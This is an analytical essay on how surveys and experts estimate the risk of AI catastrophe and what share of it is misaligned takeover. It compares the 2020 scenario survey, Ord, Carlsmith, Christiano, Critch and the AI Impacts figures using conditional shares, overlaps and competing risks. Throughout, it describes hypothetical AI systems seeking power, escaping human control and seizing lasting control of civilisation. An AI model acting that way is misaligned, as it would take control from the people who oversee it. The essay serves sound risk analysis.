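The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the five scenarios and 25% for "other". So the average respondent did not think the *Superintelligence* scenario was much more likely than the rest, although researchers had studied it far more closely.

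Hardly any respondents thought the scenarios were equally likely. Almost all (96%) gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. But every scenario, including "other", got 70% or more from at least one respondent. The average distance between an answer and the mean was 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario, that distance would have been about 28 points, so they were roughly a third to two-thirds of the way to total disagreement.

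The respondents weren't confident in their answers either. They rated their certainty from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing answers at random, and the median rating was 2.

Scott Alexander, who had seen the unpublished full results, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that respondents who worked in policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while those in technical jobs were more worried about failures to solve hard optimisation problems. Judging from the graphs, he put the difference at something like 10% against 15%. People may choose their field because of what worries them, or they may come to worry about whatever they study. Either way, the survey's average depends on who was invited.

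### Is there a newer survey?

The respondents answered more than six years ago, long before any AI agent had broken into a third party's systems during a test. They also belonged to a small community, and most of them had chosen their jobs because they thought AI might be dangerous. A recent survey of a wider group would be better, but nobody seems to have published one that divides the risk among scenarios in this way.

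In 2023, a larger survey by AI Impacts asked each AI researcher one of three very similar questions about the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster. The median answer to each question was 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. We could use those answers for the total in our calculation, but not for the shares.

In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question wasn't limited to AI, so the 25% can't be used as the total risk from AI. On balance, they wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to take over, and slightly fewer for preventing misaligned takeover. They may have changed their minds about which danger is likelier, or they may just think human takeover is more neglected.

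Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of a wider group of AI researchers named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their biggest worry, compared with 11% for malicious use and 10% for misuse. These percentages measure what worries researchers most, so they shouldn't be read as conditional shares. Someone can worry most about fraud because it is happening now and still think that, if a catastrophe wiped out humanity, AI would most likely be in control.

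The 2020 survey is therefore useful mainly as an example of how much the definition matters. Its numbers are realistic enough for that, but they shouldn't be treated as a current estimate of what experts believe.

### Why the medians do not add up

The formula works only if the conditional shares total 100%. The published summary of the survey doesn't mention a rule that each person's answers had to do so. Anyone who divided 100% among six exclusive options would meet this condition automatically, but according to a later comment by Clarke, the survey team asked respondents not to give estimates for scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour. Some respondents may therefore have left scenarios blank.

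The means provide a rough check. If all 75 people had divided 100% among all six options, the means would add up to 100%. One mean was 25% and the other five were between 15% and 18%, so the total was probably slightly over 100%. Skipped answers could easily explain a small excess.

Five of the medians are between 10% and 12.5% and the sixth is 20%, so they add up to much less, between 70% and 82.5%. Medians need not add up to 100% even when each person's answers do, so the shortfall is not a mistake. Suppose three forecasters consider three kinds of misaligned AI. Each gives 50% to a different kind, 5% to each of the other two, and the remaining 40% to something else entirely. The median for each kind is 5%, so the three medians add up to 15%, even though every forecaster puts the total for the three kinds at 60%.

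Similarly, the survey's medians for *Superintelligence*, Part II and Part I add up to between 30% and 37.5%. But when Clarke and colleagues added up each person's three answers and took the median of the totals, they got 50%.

Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, adds the medians for the other three options (war, misuse and "other") and concludes that they covered around 40% of the probability. The means suggest at least 55%. Martin says the figure is based on medians, but a reader who used it as a share would underestimate these scenarios by about 15 percentage points. Means are safer for this purpose because the mean of a total equals the total of the means, as long as everybody has answered every question. However, a few extreme answers can change a mean considerably.

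### Three shares from the same beliefs

Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to each of the five scenarios and 25% to "other", which is close to the survey's means and adds up to 100%. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The table shows three ways she could count misaligned takeover.

| Scenario | Conditional share | Weight if only deliberate AI takeovers count | Weight if Part I also counts | Weight if all of "other" counts too |
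|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | 15% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Part II | 15% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Part I | 15% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| War | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 25% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Misaligned takeover's share** | | **30%** | **45%** | **70%** |
| **Probability of misaligned takeover** | | **6%** | **9%** | **14%** |

Her published figure could rise from 6% this year to 14% next year only because she changed what she counts as a takeover. Readers would probably assume that something alarming had happened.

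The first disputed weight is for Part I. In the survey's description, people lose *some* of their influence, whereas this report's definition of misaligned takeover requires AI systems to gain lasting control of civilisation. An economy that manipulates its customers forever, while elections still decide a few important things, would fit the survey's description without quite being a takeover. If she thinks half of the Part I catastrophes would count as takeovers, the weight for Part I is 0.5. The share is then 37.5%, and the probability of misaligned takeover is 7.5%.

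War and misuse have a weight of 0 in every column because people direct the catastrophe and any power gained from it goes to them. The weight is 0 even if the AI helped a terrorist after its developer had trained it to refuse. A broad count of *misalignment* would include that case, though, so misalignment's share could be as high as 85% if the AIs in all the misuse scenarios had disobeyed their training. Anyone who quotes a share should say whether it is for takeover or for misalignment in general.

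The choice of definition multiplies the forecaster's answer by up to 2.3 in this example, but people disagree even more about the total risk. Astral Codex Ten gives the respondents' median for AI-related catastrophe as about 10%, with individual estimates from 0.1% to 100%. They also disagree about the shares. Anyone who put 70% on *Superintelligence* would get a share of at least 70% under the narrowest definition, and anyone who put 70% on misuse could get no more than 30% under the widest. Agreeing on definitions would not resolve these disagreements, but it would make clear that they are about AI rather than about terms.

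### How much of "other" is misaligned takeover?

In the example, "other" changes the share by 25 percentage points, more than any named scenario could. It is also the hardest category to weight, because most of the ideas people had in mind had never been made public.

Martin had access to the respondents' descriptions. Some wrote about critical infrastructure that becomes so automated that failures spread and cause crises. Others imagined a slow erosion of values, institutions and human abilities, or AI systems that run things without human oversight, like a bureaucracy. Respondents also described AI systems that pursue the goals people specified and seem aligned, but do harm that nobody anticipated.

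Some of these scenarios would count as misaligned takeover under a broad definition. An automated bureaucracy that nobody can overrule could have lasting control, and an AI that seems aligned but isn't sounds much like Part I. The infrastructure failures look more like the reserve run, since no AI ends up in charge. Martin mostly sorts the "other" scenarios into groups such as social decay, totalitarianism, and futures that seem pleasant but are much worse than they could have been. But Martin was writing about catastrophes that come from human decisions, and someone looking for misaligned AI might have interpreted a few of the same answers differently.

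The 70% in the table is therefore an upper bound, correct only if every "other" catastrophe ended with misaligned AI in control. If a quarter of them did, "other" would contribute 0.25 × 25%, or about 6 percentage points. The share would then be about 51%, and the probability of misaligned takeover about 10%.

Martin also scores scenarios from 1 to 10 for plausibility, and says that a takeover like Part II would score about 4. Dividing each score by the total would not give conditional shares, because Martin intends the scores only as a ranking. A scenario with a score of 8 is more plausible than one with a score of 4, but it might be twice as likely or fifty times as likely.

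### When the same catastrophe is in two categories

So far the scenarios have been mutually exclusive, but forecasters often publish separate probabilities for misalignment and misuse without saying how far they overlap. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe involving misalignment and an 8% chance of one involving misuse. Adding these gives the chance of a catastrophe involving either (18%) only if no catastrophe involves both.

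Say that in 4 of every 100 futures, a would-be dictator gives an AI control of an army, and the AI takes over for itself. The forecaster has included these futures in both of her figures, so the total is

10% + 8% − 4% = 14%

Of these 14 percentage points, misalignment alone accounts for 6, misuse alone for 4, and the two together for 4. Counting the whole overlap as misalignment makes misalignment's share 10/14, or 71%. Counting it as misuse gives 6/14, or 43%, and splitting it evenly gives 8/14, or 57%.

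If every catastrophe in the overlap needed both faults, better alignment would prevent all of them, and misalignment's attributable fraction would be 71%. If either fault alone were enough for each of them, better alignment would prevent only the 6 catastrophes that involve misalignment alone, and the attributable fraction would be 43%. Either fault was enough in the would-be dictator's case if we count a dictatorship as a catastrophe, because a perfectly obedient AI would have put him in power instead. A forecaster who only wants to know how often AI ends up in control should still count his case as misaligned takeover.

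The 10% and 8% figures alone don't determine the total risk, which could be anywhere from 10% to 18%, or misalignment's share of it. If there is no overlap, misalignment's share is 56%. If every misuse catastrophe also involves misalignment, its share is 100% when the overlap is counted as misalignment and 20% when it is counted as misuse.

The survey prevents some double counting by excluding cases of *Superintelligence* and Part II from Part I, and wartime misuse from *Misuse*. But Clarke later acknowledged that the scenarios overlap. In one version of the dictator's story, he orders the AI to start a world war, and the AI uses the war to take power. This fits *Superintelligence* and arguably *War*. Some respondents may have counted such a story twice, and others may have picked the description that seemed closest.

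### When one catastrophe gets there first

Catastrophes can also affect each other's shares of the risk without overlapping. If terrorists use AI to wipe out humanity in 2035, no AI can take over in 2045. The catastrophe then counts as misuse, even if a takeover would otherwise have been certain. Statisticians call these causes competing risks because they record only the one that happens first.

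Suppose the yearly hazard is 2% for a misalignment catastrophe and 1% for a misuse catastrophe. A hazard is the rate at which something happens among the worlds where it hasn't happened yet. If both rates stay constant, and either catastrophe rules out the other, the probability of a catastrophe within 30 years is

1 − exp(−(0.02 + 0.01) × 30) = 1 − exp(−0.9) ≈ 59%

Misalignment has twice the hazard, so it gets two-thirds of the catastrophes. That makes about 40 percentage points for misalignment and 20 for misuse.

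Now suppose somebody finds a way to prevent all misuse. One might expect the total to fall by 20 points, to 39%, but the new total is

1 − exp(−0.02 × 30) = 1 − exp(−0.6) ≈ 45%

Preventing misuse lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 14 percentage points. In the other 6 points of cases, a misalignment catastrophe happens later in the same 30 years instead. The chance of this is 39% if the misuse is prevented in year 5, when 25 years are left, and about 10% if it is prevented in year 25, when 5 years are left.

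Preventing all misalignment would lower the total by about 33 points, to 26%. This reduction is also smaller than the 40 points that misalignment accounts for. The attributable fractions are 24% for misuse and 56% for misalignment. They add up to only 80% because in some worlds fixing one problem just leaves time for the other to cause a catastrophe. The fractions add up to more than 100% when a catastrophe requires two faults at once, as on the neglected grid.

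The order in which the dangers arrive can change the shares even more. Suppose misuse is possible only in the first 15 years, with a hazard of 2% a year, and takeover only in the last 15, with a hazard of 4%. Each danger's hazard adds up to the same amount as before, and the total probability is still 59%. But misuse now causes 26 percentage points of that total and takeover 33, so takeover's share falls from 67% to 56%. If takeover comes first and misuse later, takeover's share rises to 76%. Preventing misuse lowers the total by the same 14 points in every version, so the share can change without any change in what prevention would achieve.

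Alexander had something like this in mind when he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the survey results surprised him. He had expected war and misuse to score higher than *Superintelligence*, because even if all the speculation about superintelligence is right, people might use AI to kill everyone before it becomes superintelligent.

It may also help explain why 69% of the survey's respondents said they had lowered their estimate for *Superintelligence* since their first year in the field. As Clarke and colleagues point out, these respondents may have come to think that other scenarios would happen first, without finding the arguments for *Superintelligence* any weaker. In that case, the scenario's smaller share isn't evidence that a superintelligent AI would be less dangerous than they first thought.

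This is one reason not to set research priorities directly from shares of risk. Maxime Riche, a commenter on the survey, tried to do so by matching each scenario with a field of research. He calculated that, taken at face value, the results made work on improving cooperation about half as important as work on hard alignment problems. Clarke doubted the inference because the respondents were so uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and a single field could reduce several risks. He expected some kinds of cooperation to make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

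Riche replied that uncertain estimates are still worth using if nobody has better ones, and that war and misuse didn't seem to overlap much with the three misalignment scenarios. He has a point about the uncertainty. But even if the shares were certain and didn't overlap, they would overstate the benefit of preventing misuse in the 30-year example, where misuse accounts for a third of the catastrophes but preventing it would remove less than a quarter of the risk.

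### Reporting a strict count and a broad count

A single percentage for misaligned takeover doesn't show any of these choices, so it is better to publish two. For the strict count, the forecaster gives each scenario the lowest weight that a defensible definition allows, and for the broad count she gives it the highest. In the worked example, the strict count is 30%. The broad count is 70% if she knows nothing about what "other" contains, or about 51% if she has looked and thinks no definition could cover more than a quarter of it.

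She should also name the scenarios that make the difference. Each one contributes

*p* × (broad weight − strict weight)

to the gap. For Part I this is 15 percentage points and for "other" it is up to 25, while *Superintelligence*, Part II, war and misuse contribute nothing. Nobody arguing about the definition of takeover therefore needs to discuss those four. It would be more useful to split "other" into several scenarios, each with its own probability and weight. Even a rough split would help more than a long argument about exactly how likely *Superintelligence* is, if the aim is to narrow the gap between the two counts.

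The counts mean little unless readers also know which outcome she supposed had happened. The survey's definition was wide. It included futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. One respondent later said he had been unsure whether to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, if anyone had built it in time. (The organisers had meant to include such wars, but agreed that the instructions should have been clearer.)

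A lower threshold for what counts as a catastrophe would also change the shares. Our forecaster expects 20 existential catastrophes in 100 futures, and 6 of them are takeovers on the strict count. Suppose she also counts disasters that kill several million people, and expects them in another 10 futures, none of which involve a takeover. The strict share would fall from 30% (6 of 20) to 20% (6 of 30), although she expects as many takeovers as before.

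Here is a version of her result that somebody else could check:

There is a 20% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century. Misaligned takeover accounts for 30% of that risk on a strict count and 70% on a broad one, so its probability is 6% to 14%. Of the 40-point gap, 15 points depend on whether a permanent but partial loss of human influence counts as a takeover, and 25 depend on scenarios I haven't described. I put each catastrophe in only one category, based on what happened first.

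## Comparing published estimates of AI risk

Researchers and executives usually give a single "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI will cause some kind of doom, without explaining it in much detail. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Hinton says that anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

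Published estimates of AI risk may be guesses about different outcomes. Some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

### What to ask about any estimate

A reader can find out most of what an estimate means by asking:

- Which outcome does it cover: human extinction, a permanent loss of human power, or an AI takeover?
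- By when?
- What does the forecaster take for granted, for example about regulation?
- Do catastrophes count if the AI was obeying a malicious person?
- Do they count if somebody simply made an error?
- Do they count if many AI systems caused the harm together and none of them disobeyed?

The outcome being estimated matters because an AI takeover needn't kill anybody, and AI can help to kill everybody without a takeover. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all humans. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) also includes a drastic fall in population and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes futures in which AI has political control but leaves people considerable freedom in their personal lives. Such a future could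 still be a misaligned takeover, so a forecaster could expect a takeover without expecting doom as the paper defines it.

Estimates of AI risk can differ because they cover different periods, even when the beliefs behind them are similar. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he gave no time limit in the interview it cites. One person could hold both views by expecting most of the danger to come after the first ten years.

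The same article says Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% for extinction within three years, on the condition that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. To compare this with an unconditional estimate, we need two more numbers:

overall risk = *q* × 70% + (1 − *q*) × *r*

The 70% estimate is the risk if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. If the probability of that were 40%, and the risk were 10% if somebody did regulate AI or slow it down, the overall risk would be 34% (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%). Quoting the 70% without its condition would then overstate the overall risk by a factor of about two.

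Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on the conditions they assume. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, reports that the experts think 18 of 24 kinds of risk each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if people carry on as usual. With cost-effective precautions, only five stay above 10%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A catastrophe in this study could be more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, an amount a single bad hurricane can cause.

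AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a useful check for the last three questions in the list, describes four ways AI might threaten humanity's future: malign AI agents take control, AI gives more power to people with bad goals, somebody uses a powerful technology by mistake, or AI makes competition more destructive. These correspond roughly to misalignment, misuse, accident and structural risk. An estimate for "AI risk" could include all four, while an estimate for "rogue AI" probably includes only the first.

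*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered a survey question about extinction and a separate question about its most likely cause. Almost all the models chose loss of control over AI, rather than malicious use, organisational failures or the pressures of an AI race. Their answers don't show how much of the risk that cause accounts for. With four options, the most likely one might account for just over a quarter of the risk or nearly all of it. The models also learned from what people have written about AI, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

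### Ord and Carlsmith on misaligned AI

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one-in-ten chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" will cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. Torres, who quotes the figure, notes that extinction is only one type of existential catastrophe. Ord gave a separate estimate of one in thirty for engineered pandemics, which would presumably include a virus that terrorists designed with an obedient AI. His one-in-ten figure is therefore much closer to an estimate of misalignment risk than of all AI risk.

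Carlsmith's 2021 report also covers only misaligned AI, and it divides the path to catastrophe into six steps. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the previous ones had happened:

- By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
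- It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
- This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
- The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives

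0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Moderate changes to two steps could explain the increase. If he had assigned 60% instead of 40% to both the difficulty of building safe systems and the growth of AI systems' power-seeking, the original calculation would have come to nearly 12%.

Cappelen and colleagues take the opposite approach and list ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If powerful systems do appear, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires all four protections to fail. If each had a 50% chance of failing after the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and at 80% each it would be 41%. This method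 covers the next few thousand years and includes misuse by terrorists, so a result of 5% wouldn't mean the same as Carlsmith's 5%.

Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's original 5% are easier to compare, because both are about existential catastrophes from misaligned AI. The main difference is that Ord's period is about twice as long. If his risk were spread over the century at a constant yearly rate, the part falling in the first 50 years would be

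1 − 0.9^(50/100) ≈ 5%

So the different dates could explain the whole gap. Carlsmith's revision would then make him the more worried of the two. But this assumes a constant rate of risk. If Ord expected most of the danger before 2070, he was more worried than Carlsmith before the revision.

Public estimates may also be lower than private ones. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* recalled that in 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published a range of 1% to 10% for a severe, possibly existential, catastrophe within 100 years. The commenter had guessed from private correspondence that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would have given more than 10% for a similar outcome. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason to doubt that the published figures fairly represent what researchers believed.

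### Christiano and Critch on takeover and everything else

*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out the separate probabilities that Christiano published in 2023 for several outcomes. He gave 22% for an AI takeover, split into 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. He gave 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Of that 20%, 11 percentage points are for deaths caused by a takeover and 9 are for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war.

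His highest figure, 46%, was for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within the same ten years. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* divides this into the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without a takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy. Takeover is slightly less than half of the total (22/46).

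A journalist could honestly quote Christiano's estimate as 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%. One reader of his post put the chance of a ruined future at 80% to 90% and had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20%. Much of the apparent disagreement disappeared when the reader saw the 46% figure, although neither of them had changed their mind.

Christiano's estimates account for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent an AI takeover. Without those efforts, he thought his 15% estimate for takeover by systems that humans build would be more like 50%. He also warned readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% another. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That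 sounds more urgent than in 2023, but the quote doesn't include a percentage to replace his earlier ones.

Critch's estimate from 2024 is much higher. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he put the risk of extinction from losing control of an early AGI system at 35%, with most of that risk coming before 2030. He gave an additional 50% to people gradually ceding control of the Earth to AGI, with pollution, exhausted resources or war then killing everybody. This resembles his "production web" story, in which automated companies come to operate without people. Altogether, he gave an 85% chance that everyone will be dead by 2050.

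When a commenter asked whether the two figures overlap, Critch replied that any extinction following a loss-of-control event counts toward the 35%, even if automated industry causes the deaths. The 50% covers only cases without such an event.

The commenter also doubted that an automated economy would kill people slowly, because technology that advanced would probably let somebody kill everyone quickly first, on purpose or by accident. Critch agreed about the next decade, but his estimate runs to 2050. Another commenter likewise saw no strong reason to think an early loss of control was the greater danger, but gave lower probabilities than Critch.

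If misalignment covers only misaligned takeover, it accounts for 35 of the 85 percentage points in Critch's risk estimate, or 41%. A broader definition could include all 85, since people who cede the Earth to AI haven't necessarily chosen what it does next.

### When the narrower question gets the higher answer

The AI Impacts surveys show that experts of the same kind can give puzzling answers when the definition changes. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). It asked one group how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this general question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

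In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked a separate group how likely the same outcomes were to result from human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%.

Any extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so the median estimate for the general question should be at least as high as the one for loss of control. Instead, the median is 5% for the general question and 10% for loss of control. Subtracting the second from the first to find the risk from everything except loss of control would give −5%, which is impossible.

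Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. A time limit can't explain why the control question got 10%, though one reader of *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested that it might explain some of the difference. The general question had no time limit, and its median answer was 5%. A third version asked about the next 100 years, and IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that its median was also 5%.

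More likely, mentioning a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The doubled median may also overstate the effect. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so a modest change in a few people's answers can move the median from one to the other. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk at roughly 10% or more.

AI Impacts published a newer edition in September 2026, although the researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median for the general question had risen to 10%, while the mean was 18.3%. The median had therefore doubled, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. Across all three versions of the question, the mean was 18.2% from 1,489 people. If the control question again had a higher mean than the general question, the 100-year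 question must have had a lower one.

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The respondents also disagreed a great deal. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were 1% or less and a quarter were 25% or more.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for how it frames its questions. The answer format can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey that asked about human extinction by 2100 from any cause. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered with odds of "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, gave a median of about 1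 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The lower answer isn't necessarily better, since the examples may have drawn people towards tiny numbers. But a gap of five percentage points between two surveys is weak evidence that beliefs differ unless both asked in the same way.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute counts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The experts' median estimate for extinction from AI this century was nearly 3%, which IDM gives as the tournament's estimate. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%.

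In 2026, the institute asked its newer panel about a disaster of similar size. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek, the question was about AI causing the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* could count a disaster with just over a million deaths as a catastrophe. A reader who sees only "AI catastrophe" and a percentage could therefore misjudge the number of deaths by a factor of 800.

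All these definitions set a minimum amount of harm but don't specify who was at fault. A terrorist's virus, a misaligned agent and an engineer's typing error could each kill millions of people. A takeover that most people survived would not count as extinction, and might not reach the 10% threshold either. Christiano expected most people to survive about half of all takeovers. The 3% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of misaligned takeover.

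Estimates based on death tolls can also miss political catastrophes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. An AI-enabled coup with few casualties could contribute to that figure but not to the estimates for mass death.

### The estimates side by side

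The survey and tournament figures in the table are medians. "Severe disempowerment" is short for the AI Impacts wording, which covers only disempowerment that is permanent and comparable to extinction.

| Estimate | Outcome | By when | Causes that count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Within 100 years | Unaligned AI | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | Misaligned power-seeking | 5%, raised to over 10% in 2022 |
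| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | Mostly within ten years of powerful AI | Systems that humans build, and later ones that AI builds | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversibly ruined future | Within ten years of powerful AI | Takeover, war, terrorism and other failures | 46% |
| Critch, 2024 | Extinction | 2050 | Loss of control of an early AGI | 35% |
| Critch, 2024 | Extinction | 2050 | People cede the Earth to AGI | A further 50% |
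| 2023 survey, general question | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | Any AI advance | 5% |
| 2023 survey, control question | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | Human inability to control AI | 10% |
| December 2024 survey, general question | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | Any AI advance | 10% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | Extinction | 2100 | Anything that counts as AI-caused | 3% |

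Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates and Christiano's takeover figure come closest to misaligned takeover as counted in the previous section. The AI Impacts question about control probably covers more, because people can also lose control of an AI through a mistake or sabotage.

### How far apart are Christiano and Critch?

If asked about "AI doom", Christiano might say 22%, meaning takeover, and Critch might say 85%, meaning extinction. We can find out how much of this 63-percentage-point gap comes from definitions by converting both figures to the probability of the same outcome, in which AI takes control against people's wishes and most or all people die.

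| | Christiano | Critch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as quoted | 22% | 85% | 63 points |
| Leave out people ceding the Earth to AI | 22% | 35% | 13 points |
| Also leave out takeovers that most people survive | 11% | 35% | 24 points |

By this calculation, 39 of the 63 points come from definitions and 24 from different beliefs. Correcting for survivors widens the gap, because Christiano's takeover figure includes many cases where people survive, which Critch's figure excludes.

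The conversion assumes that the death of most people is equivalent to extinction. If only 70% of the takeovers in Christiano's 11% killed everyone, his figure would be about 8% and the gap would be 27 points. The conversion also assumes that "within ten years of powerful AI" is roughly the same period as "by 2050", which requires powerful AI to arrive by about 2040. If the chance of it arriving by then were 80%, and the danger didn't depend on the arrival date, Christiano's 11% would become about 9%.

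The most important assumption is that a gradual handover of the economy never counts as a takeover. If half of Critch's 50% did count, and Christiano's figure already included such cases, Critch's estimate would be 60% and the gap would be 49 points. Definitions would then explain only 14 of the original 63 points.

If our common definition instead counted any irreversibly ruined future, whatever the cause, Christiano's figure would be 46% and Critch's would still be 85%, assuming that Critch's other 15% are good futures, which is roughly how he describes them. The remaining gap of 39 points would come from beliefs, and the other 24 points of the original gap would come from definitions, the reverse of the earlier result. No single split is correct, so anyone who says that a disagreement is "mostly about definitions" should name the definition they converted to.

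This wider definition helps show where Critch and Christiano disagree. Critch's probability for losing control of AI is 13 points higher than Christiano's (35% against 22%), but his probability for everything else is 26 points higher (50% against 24%). Two-thirds of the 39-point gap therefore comes from outcomes in which no AI takes over. Better evidence about whether AI systems will scheme against their developers could leave most of the gap in place, because Critch expects the greater danger to come from an economy that no longer needs people.
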